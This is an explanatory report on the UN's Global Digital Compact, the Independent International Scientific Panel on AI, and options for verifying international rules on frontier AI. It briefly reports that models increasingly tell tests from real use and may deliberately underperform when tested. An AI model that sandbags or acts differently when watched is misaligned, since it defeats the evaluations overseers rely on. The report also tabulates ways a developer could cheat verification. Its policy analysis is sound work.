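# The Global Digital Compact and international oversight of frontier AI

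## What would it mean for the United Nations to oversee frontier AI?

The *Global Digital Compact* is an agreement on digital cooperation that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to resolution 79/1. It covers internet access, data, online safety, human rights and artificial intelligence (AI), and applies only outside the military domain. In the Compact, governments promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern the technology. The Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) in August 2025.

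Other proposals go much further. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a common one, in which an international institution would set standards for advanced AI, monitor whether developers follow them and detect unauthorised projects. The proposed institution is usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Such proposals are aimed at frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them.

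People use "oversight" to mean everything from a yearly meeting to an inspectorate. To tell these versions apart, a reader needs to know roughly how companies make frontier models and what legal force a UN decision has.

### How companies make and release a frontier model

General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, such as drafting text, producing images and writing software, whereas earlier systems were usually built for one task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes how developers make it. They first gather an immense set of text, images and other data, then use it to train a neural network, a program with many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, the data passes through the network, and an algorithm adjusts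 the weights a little when the network makes a mistake. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples.

The numbers that training produces are called the model weights. They are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

This main phase, pre-training, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The size of a run is usually measured by its compute, the number of single arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. This equals the number of chips, times the useful operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) use roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

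Regulators like to measure training compute because chips are physical and an inspector can count them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use the size of the pre-training run as a proxy for danger. They acknowledge that it is only a proxy and would prefer a rule based on an argument for a model's safety, but they think the science is too undeveloped to support one. The proxy has also become less reliable. After pre-training, developers train a model further, for instance by rewarding correct answers, and they can let the finished model compute for longer before it answers. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from these two sources rather than from larger models alone. Developers can also train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a technique called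 distillation, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A model can therefore be more dangerous than the compute used to train it would suggest.

A company deploys a model when it puts it to use, either only internally, where outsiders know little about what it does, or by offering it to the public. Customers use a closed model by sending requests to the company's servers, and the company keeps the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer can never get them back.

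Before release, many developers test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which test results before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards, and they report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most such practices were still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law.

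Suppose governments want a common rule that a developer must test any model above an agreed danger threshold before releasing it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) uses a similar example, in which powerful models go into wide use only after an evaluation has found their risks to international security manageable. A rule like this could take several legal forms at the UN, and they differ greatly in whom they bind.

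### The legal force of UN instruments

The easiest form to obtain is a General Assembly resolution, because each member state has one vote and even important questions require only two thirds of those present and voting. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss almost anything and make recommendations. If it adopted the testing rule by resolution, a government or company that ignored the rule would break no legal obligation. A resolution can still matter politically. According to the *soft law* entry in the Guide to Humanitarian Law, precise recommendations can have an impact without mandatory force.

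The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN's own affairs. It approves the budget, and under Article 22 it may set up any subsidiary organs it thinks necessary. It can therefore vote to create a panel of experts, as it did with the Panel, but that vote cannot oblige a state to let those experts into a data centre.

A treaty, such as the Charter itself, does create obligations for the states that join it. A state that ratified a treaty containing the testing rule would have to make the developers on its territory comply, but developers in a state that stayed out could carry on as before. A treaty can also be binding without providing any way to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no formal inspection process. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union violated it by running a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed the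 programme.

The Security Council can bind every member state because members agree, under Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out its decisions. Before using its strongest powers, the Council must determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures such as the interruption of trade and communications or, if these prove inadequate, authorise armed force. In principle, it could declare untested frontier models a threat to the peace and require all states to impose testing. It imposed a similarly broad requirement after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it obliged all states to act against the financing of terrorism. Baker and colleagues cite the response to those attacks as evidence that a grave enough shock can lead even rivals to cooperate quickly.

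The Security Council's voting rule severely limits its ability to oversee frontier AI. A substantive decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Companies in the United States, China and France built nine of the twelve language systems that Bengio and colleagues list as examples of general-purpose AI, so the governments with the most developers to regulate can block a decision to regulate them.

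Finally, states can found an agency with its own statute. The Charter provides for "specialized agencies", which governments establish by agreement and then bring into relationship with the UN. Under Article 59, the UN can initiate the negotiations. The IAEA, founded in 1957, is also an autonomous organisation with its own governing board. Such an agency has the powers that its founders write into its statute or that states grant it in later agreements. If the testing rule is to come with inspectors, they would most likely work under an agency of this kind, and the states whose laboratories they would visit would have to consent.

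None of these instruments can compel a company directly. The UN's members are states, and its Charter places duties on states. Article 2(7) keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", with an exception for Security Council enforcement, but even then member states carry out the decisions under Article 48. When the Council imposes sanctions, each government has to apply them through its own law. A UN text can "call on" technology companies to act, as governments did repeatedly in the Compact, but compelling OpenAI or DeepSeek requires action under American or Chinese law. The scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues reflects this by requiring governments to prove that they comply with an international agreement, and governments in turn constrain the private companies on their territory.

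### Four tasks that "oversight" runs together

Oversight can mean scientific assessment, monitoring, verification or enforcement, and each requires something different from the testing rule.

Scientific assessment is a structured judgement by experts of what existing research shows. For the testing rule, experts would have to judge which capabilities are dangerous enough to justify a threshold, whether compute is an acceptable proxy for them, and how far the available tests can be trusted. The experts would need some independence from those with a stake in the answer, but no legal power, because they would work mostly from published research. They would therefore be limited by what developers choose to publish, and Bengio and colleagues complain that outsiders know little about how companies develop, safeguard and test most advanced models. Even a perfect assessment would not establish whether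 a particular company had tested a particular model last month.

Monitoring is the regular collection of information about what developers and their systems do: which models they are training, how much compute they are using, when they ran tests, what they found and when they released the model. It needs a duty to report, or at least a reliable practice of reporting, and an office that can interpret the reports. A United Nations document on arms control treats monitoring as the first phase of verification, followed by technical analysis and a judgement on compliance. For AI, it is better to keep monitoring separate from verification, because a body can collect reports for years without any means of checking them and can start before states have agreed on any rules.

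Verification means checking that an agreed rule is kept, using evidence that the checked party does not control. The developer reports that it tested the model, and somebody has to find out whether it did. Baker and colleagues break this problem into four claims that must all hold, each of which corresponds to a different way of cheating on the testing rule.

| Claim to verify | How a developer could otherwise evade the testing rule |
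|---|---|
| The developer trained and ran its declared models as it reported | It hands over a tamer model for the test and releases another |
| The reported test results are true | It leaves out the tests on which the model did alarmingly well |
| Known data centres did no other large-scale AI work | It trains a second model there and never declares it |
| Nobody has a large hidden stock of AI chips | It trains the model at a site that inspectors do not know about |

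A determined cheat will pick whichever route inspectors guard worst. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching a violation equals, as a first approximation, the chance at the weakest point. If inspectors would notice a swapped model 95 times in 100 but would find a hidden data centre only 10 times in 100, the regime as a whole offers something like a 10 per cent chance of detection. (The approximation breaks down when a developer spreads small violations over several routes.)

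The test itself is also hard to check. Scher and Thiergart name three difficulties: confirming that inspectors examine the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having tests that measure what they should. The developer worries about the security of its weights, and the inspectors may not want to reveal their test questions. Secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved could ease the first two problems, though existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. It would not help with the third, for which inspectors would still need scientific assessment.

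Enforcement means imposing consequences when someone breaks a rule. Baker et al. and Scher and Thiergart both exclude it from verification. The nuclear regime divides the work similarly, since the IAEA inspects and reports while the Security Council has the power to impose sanctions. For the testing rule, the first enforcer would be a national regulator able to fine a developer or stop a release. If a government refused to act against its own company, an international body would step in and put pressure on that government.

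Timing matters more for frontier AI than in most fields because some releases cannot be undone. A company can shut off access to a closed model that it released without testing, but if it has published the weights, a penalty may only deter the next developer. Checking and punishing can also overlap. Chips that refuse to run unapproved work would do both, and for such tools Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

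### Accountability

An institution could perform some of these tasks without making developers answerable to anyone. Calls for "accountable AI" are common and usually vague, so a strict definition is useful. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European Union governance, Mark Bovens observes that "accountability" has become an icon for good governance in general. He defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

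Every part of this definition is needed. A developer that tests its new model and posts a long safety report on its website has usefully informed the public. Bovens would call this transparency but not accountability, because the company addressed no particular forum that could examine the report. If the company had to present the report to a committee of experts who could question its staff and publish an opinion, the arrangement would be much closer to accountability. Whether it qualified would depend on whether a bad opinion could have consequences.

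Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of sanctions, because this separates being held to account from merely supplying information. Some scholars disagree and hold that reporting and debate are enough. For Bovens, sanctions may be informal, such as damaging publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot punish anyone, but a parliament that reads the ombudsman's findings can put pressure on a minister. By this standard, an international body without powers of its own could still be part of an accountability relationship, provided that governments or regulators were ready to act on its findings.

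Bovens wrote about public officials and agencies, but his definition of accountability also fits AI developers fairly well, even though they are mostly private companies. Under international rules, the definition has to apply twice. A developer answers to its own government, and that government answers to other states for what it allowed the developer to do. UN bodies normally have a role only in the second relationship. A government could therefore give the UN a full account of its testing law while a company under that law told its regulator very little.

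The four tasks and the parts of Bovens's definition are the criteria for every institution discussed from here on. An institution may do well on one list and badly on the other. A scientific panel can assess the evidence very well even if no company has to answer its questions. A national parliament can summon a company's chief executive, question him in public and threaten legislation, but have no way to find out whether his answers are true.

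## What does the Global Digital Compact say about AI?

World leaders adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future, a United Nations meeting in New York. Only a small part of it is about AI. It has five objectives: to close digital divides, widen access to the digital economy, make the digital space safe and respectful of human rights, improve data governance, and enhance "international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity". Governments set a 2030 deadline for many of their promises under the first four objectives, such as connecting the 2.6 billion people who were still offline, but not for those under the AI objective.

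The entire Compact covers only the "non-military domain", a limit that negotiators added after May 2024. This limit suits frontier AI poorly because an army and a bank can use the same model. A government could commission a military model to which none of the Compact's commitments would apply, and the developer could later sell a version of it to the public. At the first Dialogue in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the same models and chips "have moved into the battlefield", as Donmez (2026) reported for the Anadolu news agency.

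### Who has to do what

Objective 5 opens with paragraphs in which governments mostly "recognize" things, such as the need for a "risk-based approach" and the "important role" of the UN. These paragraphs don't require anyone to act. The clauses that call for action are in paragraphs 55 to 63, as numbered in *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, a page from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU.

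Because the Compact is an annex to an Assembly resolution, even "commit" is a political promise and creates no legal duty. The verbs still differ in practical weight. Governments use "commit" and "will" for their own actions and "request" to instruct UN officials, who normally comply. They use "call on" and "encourage" for outsiders whom the Assembly has no power to instruct.

| Paragraph | Verb | Who acts | Task | Deadline |
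|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | "We will" | Governments | Assess where AI is heading, make national approaches more compatible, help developing countries build capacity, promote transparency, accountability and human oversight | None |
| 56 | "We commit to" | Governments | Establish the Panel and start the Dialogue | None |
| 57 | "We request" | President of the General Assembly | Appoint two co-facilitators to work out the terms of both | 79th session (to September 2025) |
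| 58 | "We call on" | Standards organisations | Collaborate on AI standards | None |
| 59, 61, 62 | "We will" | Governments | Promote AI that reflects many languages and cultures, and spread skills, data and compute | None |
| 60 | "We encourage" | Unnamed partners | Offer training and access to open models, data and compute | None |
| 63 | "We request" | Secretary-General | Propose voluntary ways to finance capacity-building | 79th session |

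Named UN officials are responsible for the two tasks with deadlines, and both tasks produced results on time. The Secretary-General delivered his financing paper in July 2025, and the Assembly settled the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue in August, a few weeks before the session ended. The promises in paragraph 55 have no deadline, no measure of success and no responsible office, so it would be hard to show that any government had broken them.

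AI developers do not appear in the table. Objective 5 mentions the private sector only as a source of investment and, in the case of small firms, as a beneficiary. It treats compute as a resource that developing countries need more of, rather than as an indicator of risk for inspectors to measure.

### Accountability and oversight in the text

Most of the passages on accountability are outside the AI objective. Governments recognise the need "to ensure human oversight of technology", and one of their principles is an accountable and transparent approach to the whole life cycle of emerging technologies, from "pre-design" to decommissioning. That life cycle includes evaluation and testing, which is as close as the Compact comes to requiring developers to test powerful models before release. In paragraph 55, governments also promise to promote accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI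 systems. Objective 4 notes that data governance needs accountability mechanisms, particularly for personal data.

Objective 3, on a safe digital space, is more concrete. Governments commit to safeguards against harm to human rights from digital technologies, including "effective oversight and remedy mechanisms". A state could honour this with a regulator or a court that hears complaints against AI companies, though again it has no deadline. The governments then turn to the companies themselves and call on them to:

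- respect human rights, assess their products' impact on them, "be accountable for" abuses and give victims access to a remedy;
- make their systems more transparent, including content moderation and recommendation algorithms, and give researchers access to social media data;
- explain publicly how they counter harm from AI-generated content, for instance through safeguards in training and watermarks.

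The passage most relevant to frontier developers is in the same objective, under the heading "Digital trust and safety". Governments "urgently" call on technology companies to "co-develop industry accountability frameworks", in consultation with governments and others. These frameworks should increase transparency about systems and processes, define responsibilities, and include commitments to standards and "auditable public reports".

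A developer that took this seriously would agree a template with its competitors, consult some governments, and regularly publish a report on how it tests its models, with records good enough for an outsider to check. Such a report would be worth having, but it might never be audited, because the Compact leaves open who would check it, against which standard, and who would receive the result. In Bovens's terms, no forum would be entitled to question the company and poor answers would have no consequences, so the arrangement would provide transparency but not accountability.

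The Compact lacks everything else an oversight regime would need. It has no category for frontier models and no threshold of compute or capability above which special rules apply. It does not require developers to report training runs, test results or accidents, and it provides for neither inspections of data centres nor sanctions against companies or governments that ignore it. Governments do commit, by 2030, to "monitor and review" what digital platforms do about child sexual exploitation, but the Compact contains no equivalent commitment for AI developers.

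### How the wording changed

Governments softened the compact's wording on the UN's role in AI governance during negotiations. The UN's "zero draft", from which negotiations began, called the role "central". The first revision (Rev.1), in May 2024, called it "vital", and the final text calls it "important".

The changes to the planned institutions matter more. In the zero draft, the scientific panel would have reported every six months, issued early warnings where necessary, and supported common methods for assessing AI. Rev.1 dropped both the schedule and the early warnings. The final text also omits the work on common methods, and it replaces the goal of promoting "scientific consensus" with that of promoting "scientific understanding".

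The dialogue became less specialized as the Compact was drafted. The zero draft proposed a yearly meeting where officials from government AI safety institutes and outside experts would work on compatible risk management and safety frameworks. Rev.1 proposed a "contact group" of the government officials responsible for AI safety. The final Compact has a dialogue among "Governments and all relevant stakeholders", held alongside existing UN meetings, and drops the safety frameworks. It also replaces Rev.1's promise to support interoperable safety standards with sharing best practices.

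Although the text lost detail about what UN bodies would do on safety, it gained stronger, if general, language about accountability. Unlike both drafts, the final version says that governments "will" promote accountability and human oversight of AI, and it includes a commitment to oversight and remedy mechanisms. Under the zero draft, companies would have developed their accountability frameworks in consultation with unspecified "other stakeholders". Negotiators later added governments to those consulted, along with a demand for transparency about systems and processes.

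This only partly supports the complaint that successive revisions made the Compact vaguer in order to secure consensus, which the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking the Global Digital Compact* (2026) passes on from civil society groups. The foundation, a German liberal institution, also objects that states negotiated the text almost entirely among themselves and that it does not bind them. As one example of its concerns, it regrets that the UN human rights office will now advise on digital technology merely "upon request", but the zero draft already had those words. The revisions instead weakened the plan for a new advisory service. Governments were at first going to ask for a proposal to establish one, but in the final text they only "acknowledge" the office's existing efforts, within its existing mandate and with voluntary funding.

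The Compact's defenders can reply that a universal text had to come before any universal institution. The Assembly created both bodies less than a year after adopting the Compact, and *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (dpa-AFX, 2026) traces the UN's current AI work to it. The UN also had a gap to fill, since 118 countries took part in none of the seven prominent non-UN initiatives that the Secretary-General's advisers on AI examined. The Assembly could have passed a stronger text by majority vote, but it would have done little for oversight without the support of the countries that host the developers.

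The reply works well for a panel and a dialogue, since governments had agreed on the basic idea and only needed to negotiate the terms. It is much weaker for monitoring or inspection, because the Compact contains no agreed idea of either for negotiators to develop. It also doesn't justify delay elsewhere. Donmez reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told reporters at the first Dialogue that countries need not wait for a structure on which all 193 members agree, and pointed to coalitions that had moved first on climate change.

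### The Advisory Body's plan, and why it stopped short of an agency

In October 2023, while the Compact was being developed, Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity (United Nations, *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*). The seven recommendations in the body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), overlap heavily with the Compact.

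| Advisory Body's recommendation | What the Compact has |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel with an annual report, quarterly digests and special reports on new risks | Kept, without a publishing schedule |
| A policy dialogue twice a year, where states could also share serious AI incidents | Kept, without a frequency or incident-sharing |
| A standards exchange with a register of definitions and ways of evaluating AI | Weakened: a call on standards organisations to collaborate |
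| A network of UN-affiliated centres offering expertise, compute and data | Weakened: encouragement of partnerships |
| A global fund for AI | Weakened: a request for financing options |
| A global framework for AI training data | Dropped: a working group on data governance in general |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | Changed: a request for a proposal for an office on digital technology as a whole |

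The table compares two results and does not show that diplomats cut down the experts' plan. The experts' final report came out only days before the summit, while the Compact's zero draft had included a panel, a dialogue and a fund months earlier, according to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*. Some of what the Compact left out has also since been revived separately. By July 2026, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

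Guterres had also asked the Advisory Body to consider a new international agency for AI, but it decided not to recommend one yet. It thought that nobody had yet made the case for a body that could monitor AI, check compliance and enforce rules, and that member states had shown little interest in a costly new organisation. Better evidence of danger could overturn the first reason, but even alarming evidence may not create the political will for an agency. The members also limited themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year, and they doubted that the IAEA was a close model, partly because private companies hold much of the most powerful AI.

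They were uneasy about waiting, though. AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, so a response that begins only once a threat has appeared may come too late. As a compromise, they proposed that experts keep watch and named developments that might justify an agency:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state;
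- signs of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the systems of 2024.

These triggers are loosely defined. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI attached no test to any of them, and experts could argue for years about whether uncontrollable systems were likely to emerge. It left the decision to begin a formal process to member states, whose reluctance was already one of the obstacles.

The agency it sketched would set safety standards, monitor AI systems that could threaten international peace, investigate incidents and verify compliance with international obligations. The members mention enforcement when describing a stronger institution in general terms, but the strongest functions on their list of possibilities are reporting serious breaches and coordinating accountability and remedies.

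Two years later, the political mood had shifted somewhat. In September 2026, Finland and Norway called on states to explore an institution that could set standards and "enable verification", and Guterres welcomed the call, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

### Endorsement, money and review

Governments could not bind companies through the Compact, so they invited companies to endorse it. The United Nations' list of endorsers, which it updates as endorsements come in, has about 395 names. None of the leading frontier developers is on it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The best-known technology companies on the list are the chip designer Arm, the IT services firm NTT Data and the security company Kaspersky. Many of the other endorsers are charities, youth groups and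 small consultancies. The UN had aimed for 1,000 endorsements by the end of 2025, a target that its *Follow-up and review action 3* marks as "in progress".

Endorsing the compact carries no specific duties, so signing it would have changed little about how a frontier developer works. But it would have given governments and journalists a public promise to hold the company to.

The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies runs the endorsement drive. It grew out of the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy. Governments wanted an office to coordinate the UN's agencies, and the Compact gives it no authority over companies or states.

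Progress on funding has been slow. Both drafts included a request for Guterres to launch a global AI fund in 2025 with $100 million in voluntary contributions. The final text requests only funding options, which he supplied in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The aim was to help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", a phrase quoted in Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The UN's tracker, *Objective 5.9*, lists the submission of that paper as a completed milestone.

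The fund did not yet exist in September 2026. At a summit in New Delhi in February, Guterres had named a target of 3 billion dollars, thirty times the figure in the drafts (UN News, 2026). Donmez reported that Baerbock said in July that the matter would pass to the Assembly's 81st session, which began in September, and that it was too early to discuss figures. In mid-September, dpa-AFX still described the fund as something Guterres "has called for". Even a well-financed fund would mainly help poorer countries build and use AI. It could contribute to oversight indirectly, since the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also wanted it to pay for testing tools, which would let more governments examine models themselves.

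The General Assembly will next formally revisit the Compact at a high-level review during its 82nd session, which the United Nations timeline places in the third quarter of 2027. The zero draft called for a review every two years from the 80th session, each ending in a negotiated declaration, with annual progress reports in between. It also invited states to report voluntarily on what they had done. The Compact itself has one review, based on a progress report by the Secretary-General, and no such invitation. During the current session, the Assembly's president is to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to settle how the meeting will work. The review's agreed purpose is to assess progress and identify new "opportunities and challenges". This is broad enough to let a government raise the monitoring of frontier developers, but negotiators would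 need a new mandate to draft rules for it.

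## What can the UN's scientific panel on AI do, and how independent is it?

The Panel carries out one of the four oversight tasks, scientific assessment. The UN General Assembly set out its terms in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, adopted on 26 August 2025.

The panel's forty members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, speaking for themselves and not for a government or employer. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel assesses the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". Each year it writes one summary report and presents it at the Dialogue. It may also publish thematic briefs when it sees a need. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs update the Assembly and hear governments' views.

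The yearly report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel can write, for instance, that tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves afterwards, and that other industries rely on independent testers, but it cannot recommend that governments require such testers for AI.

### What the Panel has no power to do

Take a developer that releases a powerful new model together with a short summary of its safety tests. The Panel could compare the summary with published research and put its conclusions in a brief, without asking anyone's permission. It could also ask the developer for the complete results. But the developer would be free to refuse, because the Assembly gave the Panel no right to company data and no access to models. Nor does the mandate include original testing. (A member could test the model in her own laboratory and publish the outcome, which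 would then count as existing research, but she would have only the access that the developer gives its customers.)

The first draft of the resolution was worded more loosely. The International Chamber of Commerce, or ICC (2025), commenting on that draft, quotes a clause under which the Panel would have worked "including by undertaking analysis and identifying capacity building gaps and model biases". The Panel could have argued that this clause let it run experiments on models, which is much harder to argue under the final wording.

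Developers are not accountable to the Panel under Bovens's definition, because no company has to answer its questions. The Panel itself is accountable to governments, which can question its co-chairs and decide whether it continues.

### Choosing the members

IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports that Secretary-General Guterres issued an open call for candidates in October 2025. Candidates had until the end of that month to submit a form and a CV, according to *Call for applications for the Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice to scientists from the Portuguese research funder FCT. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* states that the position is unpaid. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each seat.

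Reviewers then assessed the candidates on their expertise in AI and related fields. The United Nations says the final 40 were chosen in a further step that also took account of discipline, geography and gender. Guterres announced on 4 February 2026 that he had submitted his list, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Later that month, the Assembly voted to appoint the members, over the objection of the United States.

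The Secretary-General controlled the most important step, which was cutting the list from 2,600 names to 40. His list had one name for each seat, so the Assembly could accept or reject it but could hardly choose among candidates. Governments had considered another method. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a May 2025 draft (Rev.1) under which a committee of 20 would have appointed the Panel. Member states would have nominated half of the committee and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other half. This would have reduced his influence, but it would also have given governments a direct role in choosing scientists who were supposed to be independent of them.

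The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, published on 4 June, no longer included the committee. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, it had fewer details about both new bodies than earlier versions. Two weeks later the campaign group Global Partners Digital, in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), reported "serious concerns" about whether the bodies would be transparent and effective. Whether or not the criticism influenced them, negotiators added most of the present safeguards within days.

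| Subject | Rev.2 (4 June) | Rev.3 (24 June) | Rev.4 | Final text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing conflicts of interest | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Limit on similar members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| UN employees | Eligible | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Whose nominations get "due consideration" | States and others | States and others | No such clause | States only |
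| Donations | Allowed | Allowed, but public | Allowed, but public | Allowed, but public |
| Updates to the Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
| Panel's future at the 2027 review | "shall be reviewed" | "may be considered and decided" | As Rev.3 | Almost as Rev.3 |

Negotiators also tightened the military exclusion. Rev.3 of the draft resolution explicitly limited it to non-military AI, according to Digital Watch. Rev.4 extended this limit to the Panel's own activities, so members could no longer argue that a military use of a civilian model fell within their remit.

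The rule on conflicts of interest became stronger but slightly vaguer after Rev.2, which would have made it optional for candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. They now have to disclose "all conflicts of interest" when they apply and for as long as they serve. But the Assembly did not require the declarations to be published, name anyone to examine them, or specify what happens when a member has a conflict. As a result, a donor to the Panel faces more public scrutiny than a member who owns shares in an AI company.

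Employees of AI companies may also serve, as long as no more than two come from the same firm. There is a case for including them, because much of the practical knowledge about frontier models is inside those firms, but their inclusion makes published declarations of interest more important. The *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) lists each member's country but not their employer.

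The nationality limit has spread the Panel's 40 seats across 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, but nationals of those two countries hold only four seats. Neither country can control the Panel by numbers alone, although nationality is a rough guide to loyalty when so many scientists work abroad.

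Once appointed, members have the legal status of UN "experts on mission". Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about the work from any government or other source. This promise guards against orders, but it does less to protect the independence of a member whose laboratory depends on state or company money and who can guess which findings would be unwelcome.

### Who pays, who staffs it and who can end it

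The Assembly created the Panel without a budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support the work "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to donate. Those resources are scarce. When Guterres introduced the Panel's first report on 1 July 2026, he began with the UN's cash problems, according to a United Nations transcript. Some states do not pay their dues on time, and until 30 June the rules had required the UN to return "unspent" money it had never received.

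The Panel relies on gifts. It thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic funder, for cash and in-kind help, and says it could not have done its job without them. None of these donors is a frontier developer, but one could give next year as long as the gift was public. The acknowledgement doesn't list amounts, so an outsider can't tell whether one donor pays for most of the work. With only four donors, the Panel might have to cut its meetings or briefs if two lost interest, even if nobody interfered with its findings.

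The Panel's staff come from the UN. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, and officials from five UN bodies, including ITU and UNESCO, served as rapporteurs. The three people who helped with drafting and editing work for the United Nations University but answer to the Panel on content, which is meant to protect its independence. They still share their work with the rest of the secretariat. The Panel says it had full discretion over the report's contents, and there is no sign that officials changed its findings on AI.

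The Panel assumes the UN's leading role rather than deriving it from research. The members start from "the premise that the United Nations is the foremost global forum" for risks on this scale, and they call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, states and scientists. They also list other venues and describe the UN as complementary to them. UN officials supported the drafting, which will matter to readers who doubt that the UN should lead on AI. The UN has also overstated what the Panel did. In a United Nations press release, its digital envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the secretariat, called the facts in the report "independently verified". The Panel had independently reviewed published research, which is useful, but it had not verified any developer's claims.

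The Assembly may decide at the Compact's review in 2027 whether the Panel's mandate continues. The members' terms run until February 2029, so governments could close or reshape the Panel more than a year before those terms end. The next annual report is due only months before the review, which gives the Panel a reason to avoid offending influential states. Individual members have less to fear than the Panel itself, since they are unpaid and have careers elsewhere.

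### How the first report came about

The members held their first meeting in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. In between, they met in person for three days in Madrid and held over 60 meetings online. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, told reporters at the launch that the drafting took "about a month and a half" and used data up to May. The other co-chair is Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also leads the International AI Safety Report.

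They divided the subject into seven domains:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Frontier AI comes up in several of these, but the Panel also gives plenty of space to other topics, such as crop forecasting and machine translation into Tigrinya.

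Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that forty people from different backgrounds don't drift towards the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. In her account, what survived was the minimum on which everyone agreed. That does not quite match the report's disclaimer, which describes a "broad consensus" and expects no member to endorse every point. The members recorded no votes or named dissents and did not grade their findings by confidence, so a government cannot tell which sentences all 40 would defend and which ones a few merely tolerated.

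### What the Panel found about frontier AI

The Panel reports that AI capabilities are advancing rapidly and that progress may be speeding up. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to defeat general-purpose models, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The Panel also uses data from METR, which measures how long a task would take a human expert and then checks whether an AI agent (a system that plans and acts by itself) can finish it. The length of task that the best agents can complete had been doubling every 6.6 months, but since October 2024 it has doubled every 4.6 months.

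The panel's members explain that test scores are unreliable evidence. The answers may have been in a model's training data, which inflates its score, and a model that detects it is being tested may deliberately underperform.

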